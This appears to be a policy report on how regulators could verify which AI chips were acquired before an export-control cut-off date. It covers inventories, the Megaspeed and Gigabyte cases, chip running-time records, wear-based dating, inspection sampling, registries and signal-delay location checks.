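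A dishonest company could also prepare ten inventories, claiming anything from 1,000 to 10,000 servers, and publish all ten hashes. It could later reveal whichever inventory suited it. The regulator can prevent this by accepting only one hash from each company, filed under the company's name by a deadline.

If a regulator asked every company for a hash of its list on the day it announced a rule, it could later check that the list had not changed since then, and no company would have to reveal commercial secrets that day. It is too late to do this for a retroactive cut-off date. The best substitutes are copies that others already had, such as lenders, insurers and tax offices.

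### The records in the Megaspeed case

Investigators looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, have needed records from several countries. The company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more. US officials suspect that some of the hardware went to China in breach of export controls.

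Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and carried out a check at Megaspeed that June. The authorities had not disclosed any charges when they confirmed the investigation in mid-November 2026. A week later the department put Megaspeed and six related firms on its trade blacklist.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said press reports had made claims "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang*. It has hired a US law firm to inventory its chips. An inventory from late 2026 can show what Megaspeed has now, but the lawyers would have to match the serial numbers to old delivery records to establish what it had in 2024.

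Singapore's police wanted to know whether servers that had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, they couldn't rely on the declarations alone and needed records from the countries where the servers began and ended their journey. The police had trouble getting these records.

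Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained of "limited cooperation" from the American server maker Super Micro. Super Micro disputes this, saying in Soha's Vietnamese report *Megaspeed, Singapore nói rõ về các vụ việc liên quan Alice Huang* that it always answered Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence of offences relating to the declarations by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, but they are still investigating Megaspeed. A regulator checking a cut-off date would also depend on the seller's cooperation whenever the seller was in another country.

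Journalists have learned more from serial numbers. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of a GB300 rack in a Chinese bank's filing. A Shanghai company had offered the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). A public warranty database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, of Taiwan. Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack, or when. *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, in The Straits Times, reports that three days after the story appeared, Gigabyte said it had traced the equipment to shipments made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

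Given the shipment, the Shanghai company can't have had the rack before late 2025, and if the bank filing is accurate, it had the rack by November 2026. The rack would therefore not be exempt under a cut-off at the end of 2024. If the cut-off were 30 June 2026, further records would be needed to determine whether it was exempt, starting with the Malaysian customer's. Another company at the same site reported 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so those servers are much harder to trace.

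The *New York Times* later matched nearly 400 servers to manufacturers' records in the same way. DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal* reports that Gigabyte's warranties on most of the H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025, but that it is unclear when the servers reached China. The H200 became eligible for licensed export to China in December 2025, so an H200 server whose warranty began in August 2025 could have arrived before or after that change.

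Loan records can help establish the latest date by which hardware could have been acquired, because a lender wants to know that its collateral exists. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports a Reuters study of a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment used as collateral for loans and leases. The filings list up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, all linked to companies connected with Huang. They do not show when or how the equipment entered China, and Reuters warns that the amounts may not represent separate purchases.

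One filing describes 128 servers, each with eight processors, and gives their combined computing power as 989 petaFLOPs, or 989 million billion operations per second. That is about 966 trillion per processor, close to the 989 trillion that Nvidia advertises for the H100 at 16-bit precision. But the H800, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023, has the same peak speed, so the figure is consistent with either a lawful purchase before the restriction or an unlawful one after it.

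### What trade records leave out

Commercial databases of customs records can date shipments and give their value, but they often omit serial numbers. The *New York Times* used such records to follow exports by Aivres, a California subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*, the Indian Express reprint of that investigation, reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers containing Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The buyers included data centres that serve Alibaba and ByteDance.

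The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 but did not list Aivres. Neither company responded to the newspaper. Nvidia said it did not support "diverted products" and that it sold to partners who worked with it to follow US rules. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* points out that the records don't establish that anyone illegally sent restricted chips to China. The records would not settle a claim to exemption either, because without serial numbers an auditor couldn't match them to particular servers.

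Prices can help identify AI servers when customs descriptions are missing or wrong. Maginfra, a Chinese company, imported more than 1,500 servers from Malaysia within six months at prices typical of powerful AI machines, although the customs entries gave no details of the chips. In May 2025 another company received an $11 million shipment in Shanghai that the customs document described as "storage chassis". But the product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 each was too high for storage and about right for servers with Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

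### Malaysia's plan to make data centres report their chips

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would also require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating.

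The government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Johari later said the disclosure duty would cover only chips under US export controls. It also quotes an analyst who warns that companies renting out data-centre space may have "limited visibility" of who ultimately uses the computing power.

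Officials could use import figures and export permits to work out how many chips should still be in the country. If a data centre had imported 5,000 chips and had permits to export 500, it should have 4,500. If inspectors found only 3,000, the operator would have to account for the other 1,500. The calculation would be less reliable for chips that arrived before July 2025, because some may have left before exports required a permit.

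The plan would be less useful for checking a cut-off date, because a chip count without serial numbers would not show that a company had replaced old chips with new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

The electricity figures can't fill the gap, since they allow only a rough estimate of the number of chips. Tom's Hardware adds that chips may be installed long after they are imported, so a rise in power use in October could come from chips that arrived in May.

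### When the owner changes but the chips stay put

Chips can change owner without being moved. A company may sell them to a bank and rent them back, sell them to another tenant in the same building, or be taken over. If this happens after the cut-off date, the records will show a new owner for chips that were in the same rack before it. The rule has to specify whether such a transfer counts as a new acquisition.

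In a lease, one company owns the chips and another uses them. Reuters found that an arm of AVIC, a state-backed Chinese aviation group, had financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to a company called Century Litong. If a rule exempted only owners, the exemption would go to the AVIC arm instead of Century Litong, which runs the servers. It would make more sense to exempt whoever had the right to use the chips on the cut-off date, for as long as that company kept them. The company could then buy the chips when the lease ended, or sell chips it already owned to a bank and lease them back, without losing the exemption. The evidence would be the lease, its list of serial numbers and the payment records. The exemption would end if the company returned the chips, so the lessor could not offer them to its next customer as exempt.

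The rule can attach the exemption to the chip or to its holder, which determines whether a resold chip stays exempt. If the exemption stays with the chip, old chips will cost more than identical new ones, and a developer can build a large exempt cluster by buying from many small owners. US law treats machine guns this way. Civilians may still trade guns that were lawfully registered before 19 May 1986, and because the supply cannot grow, many now cost tens of thousands of dollars.

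If the exemption ends when the holder sells, nobody can build an exempt cluster by buying exempt chips, but the chips lose some resale value and owners have a reason to disguise sales as long leases. Ending the exemption when the right to use the chips is transferred would cover those leases too. A more lenient rule could let a buyer keep the exemption if the chips stayed at the same site and both parties reported the serial numbers within 30 days.

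In a takeover, the buyer normally acquires a company's shares, and the company still owns its chips. Megaspeed, for example, began in 2015 as 7Road International, changed its name and owner in March 2023, and came under a new parent, Swiftdata, that November. An invoice for chips from August 2023 would list Megaspeed as the buyer, and Megaspeed would still own the chips in December. If exemptions survived every takeover, a developer could get exempt chips by buying a company that had some.

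The rule could treat a change of ultimate control as a new acquisition. BIS's remote-access rule already takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and The Vanguard USA (2026) notes that this rule requires suppliers to check direct and indirect ownership. Under this test, a group could still move chips between subsidiaries without losing the exemption, since the ultimate parent would be the same.

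Ending the exemption after every takeover would be harsh on companies that are sold for reasons unrelated to their chips. The rule could instead let the exemption continue if the buyer kept the exempt chips separate from its other clusters. This would prevent two companies with 8,000 exempt chips each from merging them into an exempt cluster of 16,000. Officials would then have to check network connections as well as the share register, which may list only a holding company.

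## Inspecting chips for signs of age

If a company's paperwork is missing or doubtful, an inspector can examine the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that countries could start physical inspections immediately, whereas having chips report on themselves would need new chips or extra hardware. It describes inspections that would count chips and use cameras to check that they stay in place. An inspector enforcing a cut-off date also has to work out how old each chip is.

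### Date codes and identifiers

Chip makers usually print a four-digit date code on a chip's package, with two digits for the year and two for the week. A chip marked 2528 was packaged in the 28th week of 2025, which began on 7 July under standard week numbering, so nobody could have received it by 30 June. A chip marked 2527 could have been packaged on 30 June, because week 27 ran from 30 June to 6 July, but a buyer is very unlikely to have received it that same day.

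A heat sink or cold plate normally covers an AI chip's package. To read the code on the package, the inspector has to take the server out of service and remove the cover, which may damage the chip. Dealers in counterfeit electronics sand off codes and print new ones, so the inspector should check the code against the manufacturer's production records.

The inspector needs to identify the chip to find its production record. The manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard program for managing its chips, lists three identifiers. The serial number matches the one printed on the board. The UUID is a permanent electronic identifier that doesn't appear on any label, and the PDI is a 64-bit number unique to each device. According to the manual, the serial number is globally unique, but several chips on one board may share it, so the inspector should record the UUID too. If the printed serial number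 differs from the electronic one, somebody may have changed the label.

Nvidia-smi runs on the operator's computer, so a dishonest operator could alter the software to display false numbers. Inspectors would get more reliable readings by starting the server from their own disk.

The program also reports the board's part number and the version of its firmware (the software stored on the board). Like the chip's model, the part number sets an earliest possible date. The firmware version is weaker evidence, because an operator can install a new version on an old chip.

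A board can also be newer than the chip on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. If such an assembly line moves an old processor to a new board, the processor will be older than the board's part number suggests.

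### What Nvidia's chips record about their use

Nvidia's data-centre boards have a small permanent memory called the inforom, which stores settings and some of the chip's history. The table lists the records most relevant to a chip's age, including one kept by the driver, the software a computer uses to control the chip.

| Record | What it measures | How an operator could affect it |
|---|---|---|
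| Running time | Total seconds with the driver loaded | By rewriting the inforom, if the operator has the tools |
| Lifetime memory errors | Errors since the chip was new | By clearing the count, but only on chips older than the A100's generation |
| Remapped memory rows | Faulty rows of memory replaced by spare ones | By rewriting the inforom, if the operator has the tools |
| Power-smoothing lifetime | Remaining life of a circuit that evens out power use | By leaving the feature off, so that the circuit doesn't wear |
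| Process accounting | Recent jobs and how long they ran | By clearing the list or running enough new jobs to overwrite it |

Memory errors are a poor measure of a chip's age because they happen irregularly. One chip may have none after a year while another has several in a week.

The running time is more useful. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as the cumulative number of seconds the chip has had the driver loaded. Nvidia's *Change Log* shows that the function for reading it was added between versions 590 and 595 of the company's management library. The *Change Log* also lists an older function that reads when the store holding the running time was last written to, so the store predates the newer function. An inspector would need Nvidia to confirm which models have kept a full count since they left the factory.

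The running time doesn't include a calendar date, but it can set a latest possible date for first use, because a chip can't have run for longer than the time since somebody first switched it on:

latest possible date of first use = inspection date − running time.

Suppose an inspector reads a running time of 20,000 hours, or about 833 days, on 1 July 2027. Somebody must have been using the chip by 20 March 2025. If the cut-off was 30 June 2025 and the exemption stays with a chip when it is sold, this date is enough to prove the claim. If the exemption depends on who held the chip, the company must also show that it didn't buy the chip second-hand in 2026.

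At an inspection two years after the cut-off, a chip needs at least two years of recorded running time to show that it was in service by the cut-off. A chip that entered service on the cut-off date would need to have run without a break, while one that entered service a year earlier would need to have run for two-thirds of its life. Idle time counts as long as the driver stays loaded. On Linux, the driver unloads by default when no program is using the chip, so the recorded time may be too low. An undercount would weaken an honest company's evidence but couldn't make a new chip look old.

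To make a new chip look old, a company would have to raise its recorded running time. None of the manual's options for modifying a device does this. However, the manual refers to the version of the inforom "flashed on the board", which suggests that somebody with the right tools could rewrite the inforom. A regulator should ask Nvidia who has those tools before accepting a running time as proof of an exemption.

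### Wear as a clock

Chips also slow down with use. While a transistor is switched on, electric charge gradually collects in its insulating layers, which raises the voltage it needs to switch. If the voltage stays the same, it switches more slowly. Engineers measure this slowdown to predict when chips will fail, and security researchers have used it to catch dealers who sell chips from scrapped equipment as new.

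In 2008 Tae-Hyoung Kim, Randy Persaud and Chris Kim at the University of Minnesota described a sensor called the "silicon odometer". It has two ring oscillators, which are loops of transistors that send a signal round and round. One is in use while the other stays off, and as the first ages, its frequency falls slightly below the second's. By measuring the difference, their test chip could detect a slowdown of 0.02%. Each measurement was kept to two microseconds because transistors start to recover when the stress stops.

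Xuehui Zhang and Mohammad Tehranipoor (2014) proposed similar sensors for detecting recycled chips and tested them in simulations and on test chips. They and Kan Xiao had earlier simulated a method that needs no sensor. It times signals through a chip's ordinary circuits and compares the timings with those from chips known to be new.

These methods are meant to distinguish used chips from unused ones. In a dispute over a cut-off date, chips acquired before and after the date have probably all been used, so an inspector would have to estimate how long each had been in use. The 0.02% figure is the precision of a laboratory sensor, not the error rate of a test that dates chips.

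A common approximation for one of the main kinds of ageing shows the difficulty. If *d* is the slowdown, *t* the time in use, and *k* a number that depends on temperature and voltage, then

*d* = *k* × *t*^(1/6).

Most of the slowdown therefore happens early. A chip that is 2% slower after three years was already 1.87% slower after two. A sensor as precise as the silicon odometer could measure the difference, but the inspector would also need to know *k*. If a chip ran hotter than the inspector assumed and its slowdown was 10% larger as a result, it would appear to have run for 77% longer than it had (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77), so two years of use would look like three and a half.

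If the chip had no built-in sensor, the inspector would also need to know how fast it was when new, because new chips of the same model can differ in speed by several per cent.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that dates AI chips by their wear. In the closest large study, George Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) analysed failures among the 18,688 Nvidia chips in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, over more than 100,000 chip-years of operation. They found that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine cooled each chip, which varied with the chip's position. Heat speeds up gradual slowing as well as failure, so two chips installed in the same room on the same day could show different amounts of wear.

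Even a perfect measurement of wear would show how long a chip had run, not when it was bought. A chip hardly ages in storage, whereas plutonium decays at the same rate whatever its owner does with it. A chip bought in May and stored for a year would look newer than one bought in July and run constantly. Wear may be more useful for checking the recorded running time. If the inforom records 20,000 hours but the chip is as fast as when it left the factory, somebody has probably changed the record.

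### Signed certificates of running hours

Future chips could keep a record that their owners can't change. O'Gara and colleagues propose that AI chips issue digital certificates recording, for example, how many hours they have been active. Each chip would create a pair of cryptographic keys and store the private key in secure hardware on the chip. The regulator would receive the public key. A meter on the chip would count the hours, and the chip would sign the total with its private key. Anyone with the public key could then check which chip had issued the certificate and that nobody had altered it.

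The signature doesn't prove that the number is correct. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset chips' existing performance counters. The proposed certificates would need a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Saving every change to permanent memory would be slow and would wear the memory out, so they suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last save if the electricity fails.

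The paper also mentions a simpler design without the capacitor, which rounds the total up each time the chip starts. This is sensible for a rule that limits how much a chip may run, because cutting the power wouldn't give the owner any uncounted hours. But it would be a mistake for a cut-off date. If each restart added an hour, an owner could make a new chip look six weeks older by restarting it a thousand times. A counter for dating chips should round down instead.

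O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a real-time clock, which would be even more useful. Because it keeps calendar time, a chip could sign a statement that it first ran on 12 May 2028. This would set a latest possible date even if the chip then spent years in storage. The owner could still forge such statements by extracting the private key, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing secure hardware was not designed to resist owners who can take the chip apart.

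None of this can establish when somebody acquired a chip already in use. A firmware update might let some existing chips sign certificates, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding a second processor beside an existing chip for location checks. With either change, secure counting would start on the day it was made. If the new system copied the old running time from the inforom, it would sign a number that the owner might already have altered.

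### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't remove the heat sinks from 100,000 chips, but they can examine a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on a company's list are "post-date", meaning that the company acquired them after the cut-off. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is not post-date is 1 − *f*, and the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes no post-date chips is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one, the inspectors need

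*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*).

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses this formula to estimate the cost of inspecting the world's AI chips. He assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The table applies the formula and this assumption to a list of 100,000 chips, with *p* at 95%.

| Share of post-date chips | Number of post-date chips | Chips to inspect | Computing time lost, in chip-days |
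|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 299,500 |

Finding one post-date chip would take up less than an hour and a half of the company's total computing time if the company had 5,000 such chips, but three days if it had only 100.

When the list is long, its length hardly affects the number of chips inspectors need to examine. The formula slightly overstates that number because it allows for picking the same chip twice. For a list of 10,000 chips, 100 of them post-date, the exact figure is about 294 instead of 299. The formula fails for short lists. If one chip out of 1,000 is post-date, inspectors need to examine 950, but the formula gives 2,995.

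The sample also has to be random. In Baker's scheme, inspectors choose identifiers from the declared list and the operator gives them access to those chips. An operator could claim that a chip it didn't want inspected had just been shipped elsewhere, so Baker suggests requiring each site to keep chips for a minimum period before moving them.

Picking whole servers can make a sample much less informative. Eight servers with eight chips each contain 64 chips, more than the 59 in the table. But a company normally buys all the chips in a server together, so the sample amounts to only eight independent choices. If 5% of the servers are post-date, inspectors have a 34% chance of finding one. They should instead choose 59 servers and examine one chip in each.

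The sample sizes in the table are large enough only if inspectors can recognise every post-date chip they examine. Inspectors who rely on date codes would miss a chip that a dealer had in stock at the cut-off and sold a month later. If 1% of the chips are post-date but half of those came from old stock, only 0.5% of the chips are detectable, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 598. If all the post-date chips came from old stock, inspectors would find none of them even by reading every date code in the building.

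If a wear test wrongly identified 1% of old chips as new, inspectors who tested 299 chips from an honest company would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Before accusing anyone, they would need to use another method, such as checking the manufacturer's production records, to confirm that each flagged chip is new.

A sample from the list can't include chips the company left off it. Baker would therefore have inspectors also count the chips in the server rooms and look for others in parts of the building that should have none.

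If inspectors examine 299 randomly chosen chips and find that all were made before the cut-off, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the chips on the list were made after it. The company could still have bought them all second-hand after the cut-off. A trustworthy record of a chip's running time might rule this out if the company can show that it was the chip's first user. For other chips, the company would need delivery records or other dated evidence that it had them by the cut-off.

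## Keeping old and new chips distinguishable after the date

An inspector who examines a chip in 2028 may be unable to tell whether its owner bought it in May or July 2025. The inspector's task is far easier if a regulator listed every exempt chip soon after the cut-off and has tracked each one since. The regulator can then presume that any unlisted chip is new, without having to date it.

Suppose a company registers 10,000 exempt chips and inspectors later count 10,400 in its server hall. They compare the chips' identifiers with the list of registered chips and find 400 that aren't on it. The company needs a licence for those 400, even if some have date codes from before the cut-off.

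The presumption that unregistered chips are new will sometimes be wrong, because owners may overlook old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced. A regulator could allow a few months for late registration, then accept further chips only with strong outside evidence. Treating an old chip as new costs its owner money, but a new chip wrongly listed as old weakens the rule for as long as the exemption lasts. The first list therefore needs the closest checking, because later monitoring will preserve any errors in it.

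### Registering and following each chip

A registry is a database with one entry per chip. The table shows what it would have to store for a cut-off date, and who should control each part.

| Information | Who enters it | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, electronic identifier, public key | Manufacturer | Nobody |
| Model and production date | Manufacturer | Nobody |
| Acquisition date and supporting records | Owner | Regulator, by adding a correction |
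| Exempt or not | Regulator | Regulator |
| Holder and site | Seller and buyer, who both sign | The same parties at the next transfer or move |
| Inspection results | Inspector | Nobody |
| Replacement or destruction | Owner and a witness | Nobody |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that BIS run a central registry of serial numbers and owners. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's current location and end user, according to a summary by PRIA, a legislative analysis service. Checking whether a chip was acquired before a cut-off date would also require its earlier locations and users, so the registry should add new entries without overwriting old ones.

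An official who took a bribe might still try to alter an old entry. The registry can expose this by linking its entries with a hash function, like those that companies could use to prove the age of an inventory. If *eₙ* is the latest entry and *hₙ₋₁* the previous hash, the new hash is

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*).

Changing entry 500 would change its hash and every later one. If the regulator publishes the newest hash each day, anyone who kept an earlier copy can detect the change.

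The next step is to link each entry to a physical chip. A sticker is easy to copy, so a stronger link is the secret key inside the chip, which the chip can use to sign a message proving its identity. Inspectors can also check whether anyone has opened crates or server cases by putting numbered seals on them, as the IAEA does with containers of nuclear material. But technicians have to open servers for repairs, and each repair would need a new seal and a record of the old one.

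Transfers are harder to follow because a chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and a customer. If an exemption can pass to a new owner, the buyer of an exempt chip has good reason to insist that every seller sign the transfer. The buyer of a new chip gains nothing from a complete record, so the regulator would have to require one.

An auditor can check the chain of custody by picking registered chips at random and tracing each through every handover. If companies record 98% of handovers correctly, only 92% of chips that have changed hands four times will have complete records. A gap in the record is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of fraud.

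Companies have sometimes sent employees to follow chips from the factory to their destination and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and open to abuse. US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can't follow the chips after someone removes them.

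The last entry for a chip records its destruction, so that its owner can't reuse its identity for a new chip. If the chip still works, a witness can check its key before watching it go through a shredder. A broken chip can't sign anything, so the witness would have to rely on its labels and the code on its package.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A regulator can check on a listed chip remotely by timing its reply to a signal. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay gives the maximum distance it can be from the landmark.

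Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so if the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds, the distance in kilometres is at most

*d* = (200 × *t*) / 2 = 100*t*.

If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in Johor after 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds through fibre. A radio link could carry the signal at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, but the round trip would still take about 25 milliseconds.

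The 3 milliseconds include any detours in the cable and the time the chip took to sign. If signing alone took 2 milliseconds, the chip was within 100 kilometres. The regulator can subtract the signing time only if it is sure the chip couldn't have signed any faster.

Supporters claim that the method is accurate to roughly 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A signal in fibre takes 0.8 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, so unexplained delays must be very short to achieve this accuracy. The regulator would need a landmark near the data centre, or several landmarks whose distance limits overlap in a small area. Even then, an accuracy of 50 miles couldn't distinguish a chip in Johor Bahru from one in central Singapore, about 20 kilometres away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes signal delay as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

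An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that owners could also use private fibre and faster connections to make it seem closer. This could fool a regulator who estimated distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not one who calculated the maximum distance from the speed of light. Someone who gained control of a landmark could falsify the measurement.

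For a cut-off date, the chip's identity usually matters more than its exact position. Each signed answer shows that a particular chip was running in a certain area at a certain time, so its use there must have begun no later than the first answer. The method doesn't work while a chip is in a crate, and an owner could hide new chips by never registering them, so someone still has to look inside the building.

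### Methods that could start within a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* judges ten methods feasible in about a year. The table shows how effective the paper rates each one for enforcing export controls, and what each could contribute under a cut-off date.

| Method | Rating | Use under a cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | High | Find unlisted chips in a known building |
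| Random return requests | High | Show that an owner still has a listed chip |
| Signal-delay checks | High | Show that a listed chip is running, and roughly where |
| Remote video inspections | Medium | Show when servers enter or leave |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Medium | Check serial numbers without a visit |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Identify who controls a buyer |
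| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Test whether sellers carried them out |
| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Show who uses exempt chips |
| Export document checks | Low | Date deliveries |
| Comparison of a buyer's stated use with its business | Low | Flags unlikely buyers |

On-site inspections can fail if inspectors rely on how the hardware looks. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors would have caught the replicas by switching them on and testing whether the chips could sign a message.

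Video is easier to fake, since AI can now generate false live footage. The paper therefore recommends cameras that sign their footage, each placed in view of another camera. During a walkthrough, an auditor could ask staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a rack.

In a return request, the regulator picks a serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner who has secretly sold the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time. To limit disruption, BIS could lend the owner another chip from a reserve, though the registry would have to record that chip as on loan.

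Researchers disagree about how well this would work. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, whose team assessed whether five kinds of location check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria, while mail-in inspections fell short on security. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates return requests highly but warns that owners might send replicas or move a label from one chip to another. Embassy staff who only read the serial number would miss both tricks, so they would need equipment to run the chip and check its key.

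CSET's team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks did. This advantage may not hold for a cut-off date, because inspectors enforcing one are partly looking for chips that were never in the system.

Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), governments have to account for the use of known data centres and also establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Site visits and samples drawn from a registry help mainly with the known data centres.

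For hidden chips, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The first two need little new technology and could be very useful for dating chips. A technician who unpacked 600 servers in August knows that they didn't arrive in June, even if the company's register lists a June delivery. However, all the technicians may be loyal to the company or afraid of it. Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for cases where thousands of chips are used over several months, so a swap of a few dozen might escape notice.

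### Monitoring that exists in late 2026

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that could do part of this work. Customers install it on their own servers, where it collects data about each chip and sends the data to an online service that Nvidia runs. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as a way to monitor and optimise large fleets of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 20.7 million AI chips from all makers in Epoch AI's sales table, which runs to the end of 2025.

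On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. They would use it to show BIS which chips they had and where. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how audits will verify locations.

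Before the announcement, participation was mostly voluntary. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that cloud companies in the region had to join to become official Nvidia partners, but that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. A regulator relying on the software would need the right to see the location data and keep dated copies.

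The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Citing people familiar with the negotiations, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

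*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version of the Act, which could differ from the final one. The March version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. If the Act became law in December 2026, chips might go without the new protection until December 2027. The department could choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of signal-delay checks. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for a regular visit by moving chips out of the building. The part of the Act that would most help a cut-off regulator is the record of each chip's location and user, which Rehman wants to be compulsory.

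A government can also make monitoring a condition of supply. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, handles restricted American hardware under a set of controls it calls its Regulated Technology Environment. These controls grew out of a 2024 deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and both companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent, provided that it met security and reporting requirements. If G42's reports list each chip's serial number and arrival date, they could serve as a registry for that one owner.

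### Trust, cost and older hardware

Foreign buyers worry that a chip that can report its location might do other things for the US government. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, which Nvidia denies. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that Fleet Intelligence can't switch chips off and that customers can examine its code. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that signal-delay checks protect privacy. A bare check needs only the chip's identity and the delay, and reveals nothing about what the chip is doing. But Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily customers use their chips.

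A registry is itself a privacy risk, because anyone who stole it would learn where thousands of valuable chips were. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and recommend limiting it to large-scale computing. That limit conflicts with the presumption that unlisted chips are new, because a university's one old server would be unlisted and therefore presumed new. The rule could exempt very small owners, but a determined buyer could then split a cluster among many of them.

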